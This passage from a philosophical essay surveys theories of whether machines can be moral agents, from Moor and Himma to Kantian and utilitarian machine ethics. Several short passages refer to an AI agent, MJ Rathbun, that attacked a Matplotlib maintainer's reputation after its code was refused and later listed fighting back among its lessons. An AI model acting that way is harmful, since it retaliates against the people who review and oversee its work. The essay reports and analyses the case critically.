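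In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf examined how much of its own programming an agent can change. They describe artificial agents as controlled by tables that may be unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable, a difference that the designer can see but a user may not. If the table is unmodifiable, they argue, the agent is not a moral agent and the designer is fully responsible for what it does. An agent with a fully modifiable table could eventually change so much that nobody could find the designer's intentions in it. They accept that such an agent might meet Floridi and Sanders's criteria, but they think its designer keeps a strong moral responsibility because the designer's constraints strongly influence how the agent changes. This conclusion concerns only the designer, who can be responsible for releasing something that is also an agent in its own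 right.

Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, answered the argument from design by comparing programming with having children. Parents supply a child's DNA, and they and others supply years of instruction. These outside influences shape the reasons on which the child will act, yet children grow up to act for reasons of their own. Behdadi and Munthe argue more generally that if outside influence disqualifies machines, it also disqualifies people, and that if we relax the condition until people meet it, we will find it hard to exclude every machine.

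Johnson could reply that parents don't design their children, since they don't choose the genes they pass on. But suppose a couple selected an embryo for its genes and planned every hour of their daughter's schooling. We might think badly of the parents, but we would still expect the daughter to keep her promises as an adult. We would hesitate to expect this if her parents could still change her values whenever they liked. The operator of MJ Rathbun had roughly this power, because they could edit SOUL.md at any time. Continuing control therefore seems a better reason to doubt a machine's independence than the fact that somebody made it. Such control also comes in degrees, and an operator can give it up.

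### Moor's and Sullins's classifications

Johnson's class of moral entities includes both landmines and programs that learn. James Moor, another American philosopher, drew finer distinctions in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006). He described four kinds of ethical agent:

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose behaviour has ethical consequences. Most or all autonomous systems belong here.
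- An implicit ethical agent is a machine whose designers had ethics in mind. A cash machine pays out the right amount because its designers made it do so, although nothing in it represents honesty.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify an ethical problem and work out a solution for itself.
- A full ethical agent can do this too, and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. An ordinary adult is one.

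With these terms, an engineer can describe how a machine handles ethical matters without first deciding whether it has a mind. A program that ranks patients by urgency would be an implicit ethical agent if it merely followed its designers' formula. It would come closer to an explicit one if it could notice that the formula was unfair to some patients and look for a better formula. The step from explicit to full is different in kind, because a full ethical agent might behave exactly like an explicit one. On the standard view, moral agency begins with that last step, but functionalists see no reason to require it. According to Behdadi and Munthe, Moor was open to the possibility of future machines acquiring free will.

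Sullins asked a more practical question: when should we treat a robot as a moral agent? Besides intention, he required that the robot be significantly autonomous from its programmers, operators and users. He meant only that nobody controls it directly, so a robot that somebody designed can still meet this requirement. He also required that the robot behave in a way that shows an understanding of its responsibility to some other moral agent. A robot that looks after patients would meet this last requirement if we could make sense of its conduct only by assuming that it recognises a duty to care for them.

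Sullins did not require the robot to be a person or to have free will in the sense that worried Johnson, but his verdict depends on how well we can explain the robot. Suppose that nurses credit it with a sense of duty because it keeps returning to a lonely patient. If an engineer then shows them that it returns to whichever room is nearest to its charging point, it no longer meets the requirement, although its behaviour has not changed. This seems right if the nurses were mistaken about the robot, but less so if any sufficiently detailed explanation would have the same effect, because a neuroscientist might one day explain the nurses' behaviour in similar detail.

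### Could a computer have reasons of its own?

Powers wanted more than an observer's explanation. He had earlier written with Johnson about the moral role of technology, and he kept most of her framework, including the requirement that one of an agent's states be an act of intending. But he thought a future computer could meet that requirement. He defined a moral agent as someone or something that acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a moral patient. He assumed that whatever makes human beings moral agents is entirely physical. If so, he argued, a computer could in principle have it too.

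Much of his argument depends on a distinction between external and internal intentional states. A shovel handle is about something in a weak sense, because its shape reflects the size of the human hand. A warning on a screen is about a fault in the computer, but its meaning depends on the people who read it. Powers called such states external. An internal intentional state belongs to the agent and is a reason for which the agent acts.

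Powers adapted one of Davidson's examples to show how internal states might work in a machine. Smith wants to kill Jones, believes that a hard enough blow will do it, and hits him on the head with a weapon. If Smith had tripped and struck Jones by accident, we would explain the death differently. In the machine version, a computer represents Jones as standing at certain coordinates and as someone to be killed, and it issues a command to use lethal force. If these states cause Jones's death in the normal operation of the software, Powers thought, we would be tempted to regard the computer as a moral agent. We would not be tempted if an electrical surge had flipped the circuits, because the death would then be an accident.

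The surge example shows what it takes for the computer's states to cause the death in the right way, but not that the states are the computer's own. A guided missile may also contain its target's coordinates and a command to strike, yet few people would call one a moral agent. Powers could answer that the missile's states are external because engineers put them there for their own purposes, but he would then have to explain how a computer's states become internal.

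He had two answers. One is that a program's code is the wrong place to look for reasons. If a man behaves strangely and neuroscientists examine the state of his brain, they may learn a great deal, but they will not find his reasons, which he and everyone else would describe in terms of what he believed and wanted. Similarly, finding only instructions and numbers in a program does not show that it lacks reasons. This answers people who dismiss the possibility because a program is "just code", but it leaves open whether any particular program has reasons.

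Powers's other answer was to ask what evidence we could have that a computer's internal states mean nothing to it. He could think of none, and he added that we know other people's reasons only from what they say and do. But a lack of evidence that the states mean nothing to the computer is not evidence that they mean something to it. Powers also cited Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who held that a chess program represents the pieces on the board and shows by its moves that it intends to win. Simon meant this literally. Someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance could agree that the program intends to win, because describing it that way is useful for predicting its moves. Powers needed more than this, because he wanted the intention to be a state inside the machine that explains the moves.

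Powers did not think a computer has to be conscious to have such states, and offered as proof a book, which has content without being conscious. By his own distinction, though, a book's content is external, because it has meaning only for its readers. The example therefore shows that external intentional states don't need consciousness, which nobody disputed. He and the defenders of feeling disagree about whether internal states need it.

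### Whether a moral agent has to feel

Johnson's first condition mentions mental states but not feeling, although Behdadi and Munthe read a requirement of consciousness into it. Kenneth Himma made that requirement explicit in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009). He started from two capacities that philosophers generally require of a moral agent, the ability to choose its acts freely and knowledge of right and wrong.

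Himma holds that behaviour is not freely chosen if something other than the agent directly causes it. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man has not chosen what he then does. A machine can meet this condition more easily than Johnson's, because a designer who finished work on a program years ago is at most an indirect cause of what it does today. To know right from wrong, the agent needs moral concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and it must grasp basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people without a good reason. It must also notice the facts that make a principle relevant, such as that the gun pointing at someone's head is loaded, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases.

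Himma thought that all of this presupposes consciousness, even though none of it mentions consciousness. His main reason was that moral agents are accountable for what they do, and he argued that praise and censure are rational responses only to a being that can feel something like pride or shame. Yet we also censure dead tyrants, who can no longer feel shame. Himma could answer that they were capable of shame when they acted, which keeps his requirement but gives up the simplest reason for it, that censure is pointless unless its target can feel it. And if we separate doing wrong from being responsible, as Semler does, a being that could never feel censure might still have done wrong.

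Himma's requirement does not permanently exclude machines. According to Behdadi and Munthe, he thought a machine could be conscious if it was sophisticated enough and similar enough to a human being.

Steve Torrance presented the organic view in *Ethics and Consciousness in Artificial Agents* (2008) as worth taking seriously, without claiming to have proved it. On this view, moral agents need a kind of reasoning that draws on empathy, and only sentient beings, which can feel pleasure and pain, are capable of it. Only organisms that maintain themselves, by feeding and repairing themselves, can be sentient. A computer doesn't maintain itself in this way, so it can't feel and therefore can't be a moral patient. If only moral patients can be moral agents, it can't be a moral agent either.

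Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, makes two objections to this view. He finds its notion of sentience unclear and thinks we can't establish whether a machine is sentient, so the view fails to show that machines can't be moral patients. His more important objection is that a being can be a moral agent without being a moral patient. Tollon thinks machines might become patients one day, but that they already are moral agents or very soon will be. Powers had also accepted that an agent need not be a patient. He found nothing in the idea of being a patient that a system would need in order to have reasons and act on them.

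A defender of the organic view might reply that the link is empathy. On this account, a being that has never suffered can't understand what it does to others when it makes them suffer, and without that understanding it can't act morally. This is a better argument, but it depends entirely on the claim that moral understanding requires feeling. Whether the machine is a moral patient, something people can wrong, no longer matters to the argument.

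Véliz (2021) defends that claim in *Moral zombies*. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise without feeling anything. Véliz thinks we can imagine such beings, but not as moral agents. She regards present algorithms as something like moral zombies, though only in the limited tasks they perform in place of people.

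Véliz considers eight things that philosophers have meant by autonomy and finds most of them irrelevant to moral agency. Acting without help, which is close to what Floridi and Sanders had in mind, is not enough, because a tornado does that too. Being true to one's convictions is admirable but not required, since a person who merely imitates others is still a moral agent. She thinks the relevant senses are governing oneself and responding to reasons. Véliz imagines a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. She argues that the woman's tired arms are not a reason for the robot, which is only following an instruction, because it does not want to relieve them and does not know what aching arms feel like. At best, an algorithm's "values" are a list of items with numerical weights.

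Véliz also describes the algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality private colleges in the United States. The algorithms target people in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. A diploma from one of these colleges is worth no more to an employer than never having gone to college. An employee given the same task could ask whether anyone should be doing it, and could refuse, but the algorithm can't assess its goal in this way.

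The example shows that such simple algorithms can't question their goals, which is a real defect but a different one from lacking feeling. A moral zombie behaves exactly as a person would, so some moral zombies would look at the college's results, refuse to recruit for it, and give the same reasons a person would. The defect therefore doesn't distinguish zombies from people. To show that the zombie who refuses is not a moral agent, Véliz has to rely on her claim that someone must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it.

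That claim is plausible for some people and some wrongs. A surgeon who has never been ill may treat pain too lightly until she has an operation herself. But a few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can learn that it is wrong to hurt others. Véliz could say that they understand this through other bad experiences, such as fear or grief. If so, people can understand a kind of suffering they have never had by extending what they know of another kind, and it becomes harder to say how much experience they need. Other wrongs involve no suffering. If a man secretly breaks a promise to a friend who has died, we understand why that is wrong without imagining anyone's pain.

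Véliz concludes that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are the same kind, because only a sentient being can identify an ethical problem and respond to it adequately. Semler (2025) defends the opposite view in *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, as she did in her thesis. Véliz and Semler agree about most of what a moral agent must be able to do, but disagree about whether understanding a reason requires feeling its force or only drawing the right conclusions from it and acting on them.

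Some of Véliz's evidence is also out of date. In 2021 she wrote that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. People now change a language model's output by arguing with it, although this alone doesn't show that the model treats their arguments as reasons.

Behdadi and Munthe conclude that writers on artificial moral agents have overstated the importance of consciousness. Most of these writers demand consciousness because they think it is necessary for something else, such as rationality, moral competence, free will or responsibility. Behdadi and Munthe reply that we can understand all of these as dispositions to respond in certain ways to certain circumstances. Practical rationality, for example, involves collecting facts, weighing them against one's goals and acting on the result. They think that a stock-trading system or a program that supports medical decisions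 can do this within its own field. Purves and colleagues (2015) argued that a machine could never act for the right reasons because it could never have practical wisdom. Behdadi and Munthe answer that this begs the question unless there is an independent argument for it.

This puts the burden of proof on those who think moral agency requires consciousness, but it doesn't refute them. A critic can fairly say that describing compassion as a disposition to help people in distress leaves out what makes it compassion. Behdadi and Munthe themselves allow that some notions of moral competence may require consciousness. They also doubt the assumption, common on both sides, that very advanced machines could not be conscious.

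### Acting as if the system had a mind

Linda Johansson (2010) kept the demand for inner states, but under her proposal a machine that behaves like a moral agent would in practice count as one, without anyone having to inspect those states. Behdadi and Munthe report that she accepted that a moral agent needs desires and beliefs, and perhaps consciousness. But we ascribe these to other people based on what we can observe, so she argued that if a machine shows the features we usually take as signs of such states, we should treat it as if it had them.

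Her proposal resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but it doesn't depend on his view that successful prediction is all there is to having a belief. It also weakens Floridi and Sanders's argument that we can't look into another agent's mind, because if Johansson is right, we can keep inner states in the definition and still judge by what we see. Johnson would have objected that saying a computer "believes" something is still a metaphor, however useful. Johansson could accept that the wording is metaphorical and still ask what evidence besides behaviour anyone uses to judge what other people believe.

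We have some reason to trust signs of feeling less in machines than in people. Other people have bodies and brains like ours and grew up much as we did, so when they cry out we have good reason to think that they feel what we feel. We also discount a sign when we know that it has another source, as when an actor cries on stage. If engineers build a machine to show signs of remorse, or train it on writing by people who felt remorse, it may produce those signs whether or not it feels anything. Johansson's proposal therefore works best for signs that nobody designed the machine to produce and that it could not have copied.

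Behdadi and Munthe add a moral argument for the same policy. They suggest that it is better to count some things as moral agents when they are not than to exclude something that is one. This would be reasonable if including too many did no harm. But Véliz points out that if an AI system is not a moral agent, somebody else must take responsibility for what it does. Treating the system as a moral agent may let that person avoid responsibility.

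The Matplotlib agent apologised, as a person who felt remorse would, but its own list of lessons from the affair included fighting back. If a person did both, we would be unsure whether the apology was sincere, and we would wait to see how he treated the next maintainer who refused his code.

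## Fitting human ethical theories to machines, 2006 to 2022

From the mid-2000s, several engineers took an ethical theory written for people and tried to make a program follow it, although philosophers had not agreed on whether machines can want or feel anything. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) asked the general question behind this work, which is what happens to a moral theory when an artificial agent takes the place of the human agent.

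They thought that existing theories make easily overlooked assumptions about the agent, including that she understands the concepts of right and wrong. The theories also assume that she shares the common-sense judgments people start from, such as that murder is wrong except perhaps in very unusual circumstances. Their example is the "Cake or Death" problem, in which an agent is unsure whether the ethical thing is to kill people or to bake them a cake. No human reader needs a theory to answer this, so philosophers had no reason to include the answer in one. A programmer has to supply it or find a way for the machine to learn it.

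Charisi and colleagues also held that a theory for machines must be precise enough to become an algorithm, and that an algorithm has to specify every possible situation in advance. The second claim is too strong, since a program that sorts names alphabetically doesn't contain every possible list of names. But they are right that people can apply a vague principle sensibly, and that a program can't unless something else supplies the judgment.

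### Adding up pleasure

Utilitarians ask little of the agent's mind, so their theory was an obvious one to try first. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, began with Jeremy Bentham's version, which measures well-being by pleasure and displeasure. In full, the Andersons' calculation multiplies three estimates for each person and adds up the results:

$$\text{total net pleasure of } a = \sum_i I_i(a) \times D_i(a) \times P_i(a)$$

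Here $I_i$ is how pleasant or unpleasant the result of act $a$ would be for person $i$, on a scale from 2 to −2. $D_i$ is how long the feeling would last, and $P_i$ is how likely it is.

Suppose a program plans the evenings in a care home and has to choose between a party and a film. Ann would love the party, but Ben, who is ill in the next room, might sleep badly and feel worse for three days.

| Plan | Person | Intensity | Days | Probability | Product |
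|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Ann | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Party | Ben | −1 | 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Film | Ann | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Film | Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The party scores 0.1 and the film scores 0.8, so the program chooses the film.

The team's actual program, JEREMY, was simpler. Its user picked one of five levels of pleasure and one of three levels of likelihood (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2) for each person, and the program ignored duration. JEREMY would therefore score the party at 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1 and the film at 0.8, and would recommend the party. Its arithmetic would be correct, but Ben would have a bad three days because the team had chosen to leave duration out of the calculation.

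Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine can follow this theory at least as well as a person with the same data. It can calculate exactly instead of guessing, it need not favour particular people, and it can consider every available act. That seems right, but having the same data is a demanding condition. JEREMY got all its estimates from its user, who had to know Ann and Ben well enough to supply them.

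Sanz (2020), in *ETHICA EX MACHINA*, objects that an act has endless possible consequences, so a machine can finish its calculation only by leaving some of them out. But a nurse planning the same party can't foresee everything either. Utilitarians usually distinguish what makes an act right from how someone should decide what to do, so they can allow both the nurse and the machine to stop at a plan that is good enough. One difference is that a nurse who misjudges how noise affects sick people spoils the evening in one home, while the same error in a widely used program could spoil it in a thousand. A utilitarian therefore has reason to assess the program's general policy as well as its individual acts.

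Anderson and colleagues gave up on the theory because they thought it would permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, which most ethicists consider wrong. This objection isn't specific to machines. They turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, making amends and not causing harm, and that any of them can give way to a stronger one. Ross offered no rule for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case and left that to intuition, which a program doesn't have.

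Their next program, MEDETHEX, was meant to learn such a rule from examples. It dealt with one dilemma, in which a patient refuses a recommended treatment and the doctor must either accept this or try again to change the patient's mind. The program received scores for how far each option satisfied or violated three duties. In one example, a patient whose long-standing religious beliefs forbid medicine refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. Accepting his decision scores −2 on preventing harm but +2 on respect for autonomy, and the correct answer is to accept it. There were 18 possible cases. After training on four of them and the same four reversed, the program produced a principle that covered the rest.

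Two bioethicists and the team's own ethicist supplied the correct answers, and the team acknowledged that the program can learn only where experts agree. The machine therefore learned from the human agents it was supposed to replace. This is no objection to using MEDETHEX as an adviser, which is all its makers intended at that stage. But the explanation of why accepting the patient's refusal is right still comes from the ethicists, because the principle that the program learned and can cite is a summary of their verdicts.

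### Testing maxims by machine

Computers are good at finding contradictions, and Kant's test asks whether a contradiction arises when everyone acts on the same maxim. Powers, who later argued that a computer could have reasons of its own, described three ways of automating the test. In the simplest of the three that Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered, the program checks only for consistency. We can write this as follows. Let $K$ be the facts the program knows, $U(m)$ the statement that everyone acts on maxim $m$, and $G(m)$ the statement that the agent achieves its purpose. The program forbids $m$ if a contradiction follows from all three together:

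$$K \cup \{U(m),\, G(m)\} \vdash \bot$$

Kant gives the example of a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did this, lenders would stop believing such promises, and he would not get his loan. But a program can detect this contradiction only if $K$ contains the facts about how lenders react to broken promises. Without those facts, it will find nothing wrong with the maxim.

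According to *Deontological Machine Ethics*, which starts from the same Kantian framework, the consistency test may be vacuous because it would forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. An agent can also pass the test by describing its maxim narrowly. "When a maintainer refuses my code, I will attack his reputation" fails if everyone does it. "When a maintainer of Matplotlib refuses my code on a Tuesday in February, I will attack his reputation" might pass, because hardly anyone could ever act on it. A human Kantian rejects the second version because the day of the week was not part of the reason for the attack. The program would need a way to tell which details are part of the agent's reason.

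Adding facts to $K$ creates another problem, because most everyday facts have exceptions. Lenders don't usually lend to people they distrust, but a mother might lend to a son she no longer trusts. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more, but in everyday reasoning it may not. We infer that a bird can fly, then take it back when we learn that it is a penguin. Powers's second approach uses non-monotonic logics, which are designed for such cases. With them, adding a fact to $K$ can change the verdict on a maxim. People also change their minds when they learn more, so this doesn't rule out the approach, but it fits badly with Kant's view that some duties hold without exception.

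His third approach treats moral deliberation like revising a set of beliefs, so the program checks whether a new maxim coheres with those it already accepts. When two maxims clash, it must drop one, but coherence alone doesn't determine which. A ruthless set of maxims can also be coherent. The instruction in SOUL.md not to stand down when right coheres better with MJ Rathbun's attack than with its apology.

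Researchers have since built logics that produce the expected verdicts on some of Kant's cases when the program has enough background facts. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, doubts that facts and logic will be enough. He was replying to Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson, who proposed writing Kantian principles for machines in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. One of their principles protects autonomy, so a machine that follows it has to recognise whose autonomy counts. McDonald argues that recognising a person already takes ethical insight. Camera images can be enough to tell a patient from a chair, but not to settle whether a man in a permanent coma still has the kind of autonomy that the principle protects.

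Sanwoolu requires less of the machine, proposing that maxims that pass Kant's test can guide an AI system even though it is not a moral agent in Kant's sense. Like the act of Kant's shopkeeper, the machine's acts would be right but have no moral worth. Kant's theory would then still apply when a machine replaces the human agent, but only as a standard for the machine's conduct.

### Tonkens's dilemma

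The philosopher Ryan Tonkens asked in 2009 whether a Kantian could approve of building a Kantian machine. White's *Autonomous Reboot* presents Tonkens's challenge as a dilemma. If engineers fail to build one, they get a machine that always needs human direction and is not a moral agent by Kant's standards. If they succeed, they get a rational and free being. Kant held that we must never treat such a being merely as a means, yet engineers build robots as means to ends such as lifting patients or fighting wars. Tonkens argued that engineers who made a Kantian agent for such a purpose would violate the principle they had built into it.

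Tonkens added that a successful machine would be entitled to dignity, respect and rights like those of humans, and he assumed that most people who work on machine ethics don't want to grant them. They also want a robot that always acts ethically, but Tonkens thought that such a robot would have no free will, because its rules would determine everything it did. Unlike a Kantian soldier, a military robot of this kind could not refuse a sound order to shoot.

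*What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* explains why reliability and Kantian agency conflict. For Kant, the moral law appears as an "ought" only to a being that might disobey it. A genuine Kantian robot would therefore have to be capable of wrongdoing, and the paper concludes that we can't morally want such robots, only robots that simulate moral behaviour. This conclusion doesn't extend to having children, who may also grow up to do wrong. Parents accept that risk because they have no way of producing a child who is both free and certain to behave well, whereas engineers can choose to build a machine that isn't free.

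The challenge has drawn several replies, including one from the philosopher Alejandro Rosas. White accepts that Kantian machines would have rights but denies that making them is wrong. Kant's rule forbids only treating someone merely as a means. A couple who have a daughter partly because they need help on the farm don't break this rule if they care for her and let her leave when she grows up. Similarly, an engineer could build a robot to nurse patients and then respect its decision to do something else. White also argues that we are obliged to create fully autonomous machines. This is much harder to accept, because a duty to respect free beings who exist doesn't obviously include a duty to make more of them.

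If this reply works, building a Kantian machine is permissible but commercially unattractive. A company that sells nursing robots expects to repair, reprogram and eventually scrap them, but it would have to ask for a Kantian robot's consent first.

### Players that read each other's principles

Contractarians have to explain why a free machine would keep an agreement with us. Peter Danielson tested their theory in *Artificial Morality* (1992) by writing simple programs that play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each might get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other gets nothing. A player always gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect for this reason, each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would get by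 cooperating.

David Gauthier had argued that self-interested people can escape this result if they become disposed to cooperate with others who have the same disposition, provided they can tell who has it. He had to assume that people's dispositions are at least partly visible. Danielson could simply let his programs inspect each other's principles before they moved. Four of his types show what happens:

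- **An unconditional defector** always defects.
- **An unconditional cooperator** always cooperates.
- **A conditional cooperator** cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it.
- **A reciprocal cooperator** cooperates only when the other player's cooperation depends on its own.

If each type meets every type once, including its own, it earns the following points:

| Player | Against unconditional defector | Against unconditional cooperator | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Total |
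|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defector | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Conditional cooperator | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Both selective cooperators do better than the defector, which supports Gauthier. But the reciprocal cooperator does best because it exploits the unconditional cooperator, and Danielson argued that its principle was the more rational one. Most people would call it unfair to cheat someone because he is too good to retaliate. The programs show a weakness in Gauthier's theory, since it is hard to explain why such cheating is wrong if mutual advantage is the only source of moral rules.

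Reading principles also causes a technical problem. If two conditional cooperators each run the other's program to find out what it will do, the programs keep running each other in an endless loop and neither player ever acts. The players can compare the text of their principles instead, but two players who word the same policy differently may then fail to recognise each other.

Machines suit the theory better than people do in one respect, since nobody can read a person's principles. In practice, though, the principles of most software are hidden too. For example, the Matplotlib maintainers saw SOUL.md only after the attack. A deeper difficulty is that Danielson's players have no interests. A player that scores 8 is no better off than one that scores 4, so it lacks the stake in the agreement that a contractarian requires of a party. The players can still show which policies would benefit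 a being with interests.

### Making and acting

Anderson and colleagues wanted a theory that specifies the correct act in a dilemma, which virtue ethics often doesn't do. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, defend virtue ethics and argue that machines can't be moral agents. They rely on Aristotle's view that a voluntary act must originate in an agent who knows what she is doing in the particular circumstances. In their view, a machine receives its goal from outside, in its algorithm, and only finds the means to it.

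They connect this with Aristotle's distinction between making (*poiesis*) and acting (*praxis*). Making aims at a product separate from the activity, so we judge a carpenter's skill by the table, even if he built it only for the money. In acting, the activity itself matters. A man who visits a sick friend in order to be seen visiting fails as a friend, however skilfully he conducts the visit. Sison and Redín place machines on the side of making, as tools that we judge by their technical excellence, and reserve virtue for those who act. They argue that a cash machine that pays out the right amount is reliable, but that calling it honest is like a child calling a favourite doll good.

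They similarly contrast chess with ethics. Winning at chess is a limited goal, and a brilliant player can be a terrible person. Moral goodness involves the whole agent and all of life, and it can require giving up every advantage, as Socrates gave up his life. A system that is expert in one field therefore doesn't qualify.

This is convincing about chess programs and cash machines. The claim that machines don't choose their goals is weaker, because Aristotle says something similar about people. He held that we deliberate about means, not ends, and that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. We also don't choose to have flourishing as our final end. Sison and Redín could reply that a human being's end is still internal, because it belongs to the kind of living thing she is. But then the objection to machines is that they aren't alive, and the fact that they follow algorithms adds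 little to it. Sison and Redín do hold that moral agency depends on rational life with a particular biological and psychological basis. A functionalist would ask what that basis contributes apart from the capacities it supports.

The distinction between making and acting also leaves open how to judge the use of care robots. A care robot may be only a tool, but it provides care that normally comes from a person who acts. If the robot sits with a lonely man every evening, a virtue ethicist can say that nobody has visited him, and can blame the family who sent the robot in their place.

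### Doing the right thing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) turned a similar concern into a general objection in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They argued that nobody can write down moral judgment as a list of rules, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes judge badly. But their main objection was meant to hold even if the machine never judged badly. On their view, a machine can do the right thing but never for the right reasons, because it has no reasons, whether a reason consists of a belief and a desire or of taking some fact to count in favour of an act.

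Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnic group. He obeys every rule of war and kills only legitimate targets. Most of us still think something is wrong with what he does, and that a commander should prefer another soldier if one is available. They think an autonomous weapon has a related defect, since it too kills without being moved by the reasons that justify the killing.

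The comparison with the racist is imperfect, however, because he acts for a terrible reason and the machine acts for none. A closer comparison would be a soldier who feels neither hatred nor concern, and who obeys the rules of war because he finds them as good as any others. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also consider such a sociopath, and many people would be uneasy about sending him to war. Part of the unease may come from doubt about what he would do in situations the rules don't cover. If we could be certain that he would always act correctly, it is less clear how he would wrong the soldiers he killed.

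Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's objection also depends on whose reasons matter. We don't fault a bullet for having no reasons, because we look to the person who fired it. If an autonomous weapon isn't an agent either, we could look to the commander who sent it, who may have excellent reasons. They can answer that the commander didn't choose the particular targets. So their objection is strongest where a machine makes decisions that nobody has made for it. It has little force against JEREMY, whose user has the reasons and makes the choice.

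The objection matters less to a utilitarian, who can call an act right regardless of its motive, than to a Kantian or an Aristotelian. It also depends on the claim that no machine can have reasons, which Powers and Semler both dispute.

### The halting problem

A more technical objection rests on a limit that applies to every computer. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. In outline, suppose that a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program finishes when given its own text. D runs forever if H's output is "finishes", and stops if it is "runs forever". When we give D its own text, H's output is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

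Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, applies this to machines that learn their moral principles from examples. He imagines a military drone on its way to bomb enemy aircraft that has to reconsider when civilians suddenly gather around the target. The drone may calculate forever without reaching a new decision, and in the meantime it will carry out the original strike. Nobody can build a "Moral Checking Machine" that guarantees in advance that the drone will decide. Passamonti concludes that the drone isn't a moral agent, because he holds that a moral agent must be able to reach a timely decision in every situation.

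The theorem doesn't support this. It rules out one checker that works for every possible program, but it doesn't prevent engineers from writing a particular program that always finishes. They could take the drone's program $M$, set a limit of $T$ steps, and choose a default action $d$, such as breaking off the attack:

$$M_T(x) = \begin{cases} M(x) & \text{if } M \text{ finishes on } x \text{ within } T \text{ steps} \\ d & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

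This program finishes on every input. Passamonti relies on the fact that people can't read what a trained system has learned, but a system can be unreadable and still finish. Many trained systems compute each output in a fixed number of steps.

He might object that a default is not a decision. That seems fair if the drone simply carries on because its time has run out. But a pilot who resolves before take-off to turn back whenever she is in doubt has made a decision, and she acts on it when she turns back. Engineers who choose the default may be making the decision for the drone, but then the objection rests on the earlier worry about design and no longer on the halting problem.

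Passamonti's standard would exclude humans too. He says that a human operator would always decide, even if only to carry on, but people freeze, panic and faint. Nobody can guarantee that a given pilot will reach a decision in every situation, yet we don't conclude that pilots are not moral agents. We lack that guarantee whether or not the brain works like a computer, and if it does, Turing's theorem applies to it as well.

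Limited time is a more realistic problem than endless calculation. An agent that faces 50 yes-or-no choices has $2^{50}$ possible plans, about a quadrillion, and can't compare them all before the civilians are hit. Passamonti mentions work by Stenseke (2023) on such difficulties. People face them as much as machines do, and both have to rely on rules of thumb.

### Machines as domesticated animals

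Each of these attempts applies a theory about human agents to machines to see how much of it they can satisfy. An alternative is to treat machines more like domesticated animals instead of trying to make them moral agents. Dogs safely guide blind people, herd sheep and live with families without being moral agents. People bred them for suitable temperaments and trained them to follow rules. A dog can learn not to bite the postman without understanding why it would be wrong.

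Defenders of this approach distinguish moral competence from moral agency. A competent being can adjust its behaviour to moral rules, while a moral agent can also ask whether the rules are good and help to change them. Defenders assume that machines can have only the competence, so blaming a machine would be as misguided as putting pigs on trial was in the Middle Ages. People remain responsible for machines, much as owners are responsible for their dogs. How strict the rules should be depends on the kind of machine, how much its users rely on it, and where they use it. A robot that looks after people with dementia needs tighter control than one in a warehouse. If a machine is too dangerous for any owner to control, the law can ban it, as it bans keeping some animals.

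An advantage of this approach is that people can put a machine to work without first deciding which moral theory is true. The approach also explains why a machine can be safe without being good. The analogy with dogs isn't exact, because people can wrong a dog by neglecting it, while defenders of the approach hold that nobody can wrong a machine. They conclude that people may give machines all the burdens of working together and keep the benefits for themselves. Anyone who suspects that some future machine might have feelings would want to investigate that before accepting this conclusion.

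The claim that machines can't reflect on rules can also be disputed. The domestication approach takes its idea of self-government from the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Sanz also starts from Korsgaard, but argues that a program might be capable of self-reflection if it monitors other programs, notices when their behaviour fails and corrects it. This falls short of Korsgaard's idea, because a program that notices it is stuck in a loop has found a fault in its procedure but hasn't asked whether its goal is worth pursuing. Still, MJ Rathbun's account objected to Matplotlib's rule that contributors must be human. We may doubt that the software understood the objection, but the question doesn't arise with dogs, which don't object to rules.

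A dog's owner is also easier to find than a program's. A dog usually lives near its owner and often wears a collar, so the postman can find out whom to sue. Shambaugh had no similar way to find MJ Rathbun's operator. To hold owners responsible, a society would need something like a dog licence that links each artificial agent to its owner.

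## Moral agency as a social standing, 2007 to 2026

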